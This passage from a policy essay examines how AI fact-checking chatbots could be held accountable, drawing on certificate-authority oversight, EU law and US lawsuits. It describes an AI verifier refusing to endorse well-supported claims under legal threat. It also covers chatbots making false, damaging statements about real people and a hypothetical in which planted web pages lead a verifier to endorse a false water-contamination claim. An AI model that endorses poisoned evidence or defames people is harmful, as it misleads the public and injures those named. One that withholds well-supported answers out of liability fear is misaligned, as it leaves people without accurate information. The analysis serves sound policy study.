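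Audits have missed serious faults. eMudhra's weak keys passed two independent audits and went unnoticed for 18 months. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary audit reports reveal little about which safeguards an auditor tested or how. For audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, website CAs will need a more detailed report that lists the systems examined, tests, results and any deficiencies. Mozilla expects to read these reports only when it has a reason to, such as an incident, which may be too late. But auditors may work more carefully if they have to describe their tests.

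An audit of an AI verifier would need the same detail, because "tested for resistance to manipulation" could mean that the auditor planted pages on 500 subjects or only read the operator's policy on planted pages.

### Who could play the browser's part

A platform that displays an AI verifier's verdicts is the closest counterpart to a browser. It could require a log, a corrections policy and regular attack tests, and stop showing verdicts from any operator that failed to comply. This would work best where a platform used verifiers from several outside companies. On X, the most visible case, the same company owns the platform and Grok, and nobody outside X decides whether Grok may answer there. Google also both runs a CA and judges CAs, but Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft scrutinize its decisions and keep their own lists of trusted CAs.

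For photographs and video, the coalition behind C2PA has already built something like a root programme. Its trust list names the CAs whose certificates can support a content credential, and a second list covers organisations that issue trusted timestamps. A conformance programme assesses the cameras and software that create credentials and the tools that check them. Applicants must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they meet the rules, and the coalition publishes a list of products that pass. Each certificate records how well the product protects its signing key and the image data, so a picture editor can trust some products more than others.

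Including checking tools matters because the Nikon forgeries passed in tools that did not look for revoked certificates. Under this programme, the coalition could require that check for approval. It could also hold a camera maker responsible for signing a picture the camera did not take, but it has no authority over a chatbot that examines the same picture and calls it real.

The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles requires signatories to be non-partisan, disclose their sources, funding and methods, and correct mistakes openly. Outside assessors review each application and renewal. Meta paid only signatories to check posts, so an organisation that lost that status could lose a major source of income. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, which removed most of the financial pressure to comply there. An AI company could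 apply similar principles to its chatbot, but at present it would lose little by breaking them.

### Duties under European law

Regulators can impose larger costs than any of these bodies. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Its strictest duties cover platforms and search engines, including X, that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess each year the risks their services pose to elections, public health and other public interests, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach.

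In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for selling "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts. A misleading badge is a false endorsement of identity. The following month, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people.

However, the Act regulates how a company manages risk and does not require each verdict to be true. Its procedure for reporting posts covers illegal content, but a false statement about tap water is usually legal. A chatbot that is not part of a large platform has the strictest duties only if the Commission designates it.

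The EU's AI Act mostly requires disclosure. Article 50, as adopted in 2024, requires companies from 2 August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated media so that software can recognise it. However, the Commission proposed changes to parts of the Act's timetable in November 2025. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't list fact-checking chatbots as a high-risk use, so its detailed requirements for accuracy and record-keeping don't apply to them.

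A new Product Liability Directive could help people who suffer physical harm. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured after a verifier misidentified a medicine package might have a claim under it. But according to the directive's introduction, information is not a product, so courts would have to decide whether a verdict of "safe in pregnancy" was information or the output of a defective product. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses.

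### What courts have made of AI statements

In the United States, people have mainly turned to defamation law. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault and caused harm. Public figures have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, a standard that is difficult to apply to a company whose software wrote the statement.

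In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary wrongly included an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the story was false and never published it. The court found that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or any loss.

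Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has stronger facts. It sued Google in 2025 after AI summaries in Google's search results falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts because of the summaries. If so, readers believed the false statement and acted on it, which did not happen in the Walters case.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed Starbuck at the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google over other false statements. The Meta settlement may have been fair to Starbuck, but unlike a public correction, it gave one injured person a say in answers that everyone receives.

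By the end of 2025, no plaintiff had won a US defamation judgment against an AI company over a chatbot's output. Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may not protect a company whose own model writes the statement, but courts had not settled the question.

The Walters ruling makes disclaimers valuable, but they should protect a company less when it sells its product as a checker. A company that advertises reliable verdicts invites people to rely on them, and a small-print warning that the product "may make mistakes" contradicts the reason for using it. Someone who sees only a screenshot of the verdict also doesn't see the app's disclaimer, though a court could still hold the person who posted the screenshot, rather than the operator, responsible for that reader's mistake.

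False advertising law may be a better fit than defamation, since it concerns what a company promised. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said testing showed the detector was 53% accurate on general text. Its order barred Workado from making accuracy claims without evidence and required it to notify customers, but did not fine the company.

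People can also sue over careless statements that harm nobody's reputation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because the airline's chatbot had misstated its refund rules. The tribunal rejected the argument that the passenger should have checked another page of the website. But the passenger was a customer asking the airline about its own rules, while a stranger who reads a chatbot's verdict on social media has no such relationship with the chatbot's operator.

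### The Port Ellery verdict under the four tests

Suppose someone plants three pages claiming there is lead in the tap water of the invented town of Port Ellery, and a chatbot on a social network endorses the claim. Residents spend money on bottled water, and the water company loses the public's trust.

The water company could detect the falsehood by testing its supply, if it hears about the verdict. A local journalist or fact-checker might notice too. Operators aren't obliged to tell a company when they issue a verdict about it, and without a searchable log, the company can't find out how many people received the same answer.

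A signed log entry would prove what the operator's system output and which pages it used, but not who planted those pages. The water company might get a court order for the website owner's details, but an adversary could have registered the sites under a false name. The operator's fault is also difficult to prove because no accepted standard sets out how a verifier should check such a claim, including whether it should have rejected three sites that had appeared the day before.

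Certificates had a similar gap. ZeroSSL appears to have followed the rules in force when it signed the false certificate for Kakao's address, so it was hard to blame. CAs must now test an applicant from several locations, so one that uses only a single location is plainly at fault. An equivalent standard for AI verifiers might require a warning when all the supporting pages are new or contain the same text. Attackers would adapt to any fixed rule, so someone would have to keep revising it, as the CA/Browser Forum does for certificates.

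The platform could suspend the verifier, but it has little reason to if it owns the verifier. The European Commission could act if the platform had ignored the general risk of planted evidence, but one bad verdict would be weak proof of that. A private water company could sue for defamation, but a town that owned its water supply could not do so in the United States, where government bodies cannot sue for libel.

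The operator could withdraw the verdict and notify the people who saw it, but in most places nobody could force it to. A successful lawsuit might compensate the water company. Each resident's claim would be too small to be worth pursuing alone, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no dealings with the defendant. The residents could complain under the Digital Services Act, but they would have to link their spending to a breach of the Act.

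The log would therefore solve much of the problem of proof, but the residents would still bear most of their losses. A duty to recheck a verdict when someone presents evidence of planting, and to send corrections, would help them more cheaply than a lawsuit.

### The case against heavy duties

Smaller operators would find strict duties harder to afford. eMudhra said that website certificates brought in only about 1% of its revenue and no longer justified the compliance burden, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Losing eMudhra, whose private key was the number four, does little harm, but careful small companies face the same costs. If only the largest AI companies could afford to offer verdicts, people would have fewer independent systems to compare. The Digital Services Act limits this problem by reserving its strictest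 duties for services with very large audiences.

Liability could also make verifiers too cautious. Suppose the operator gains one unit from a correct endorsement, loses *L* units from a false one, and neither gains nor loses when the verifier declines to answer. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, endorsing it benefits the operator on average only when *p* exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Cost of a false endorsement, relative to the value of a correct one | Confidence needed before endorsing |
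|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

A well-supported report that a minister took a bribe might deserve 95% confidence. The verifier would endorse it in the first two cases but stay silent in the third. Silence would benefit the minister, who could make it more likely by threatening to sue. Politicians and companies can afford such threats more easily than most of the people who would gain from an honest verdict. A penalty for unjustified refusals would partly offset this advantage, but it would also push the verifier to answer when it lacks the evidence to do so.

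The most serious objection to punishing false verdicts is political capture, because a regulator would have to decide which verdicts are false. Narrower duties, such as keeping records, disclosing changes to the verifier's instructions and rechecking a verdict after a complaint, avoid much of this danger.

These duties would still leave some victims without compensation, because an operator could follow every procedure and endorse a falsehood anyway. A fund paid for by operators could compensate them without proof of fault. But someone would still have to rule that the verdict was false, and a dishonest claimant could plant misleading evidence, obtain a false verdict and then claim compensation.
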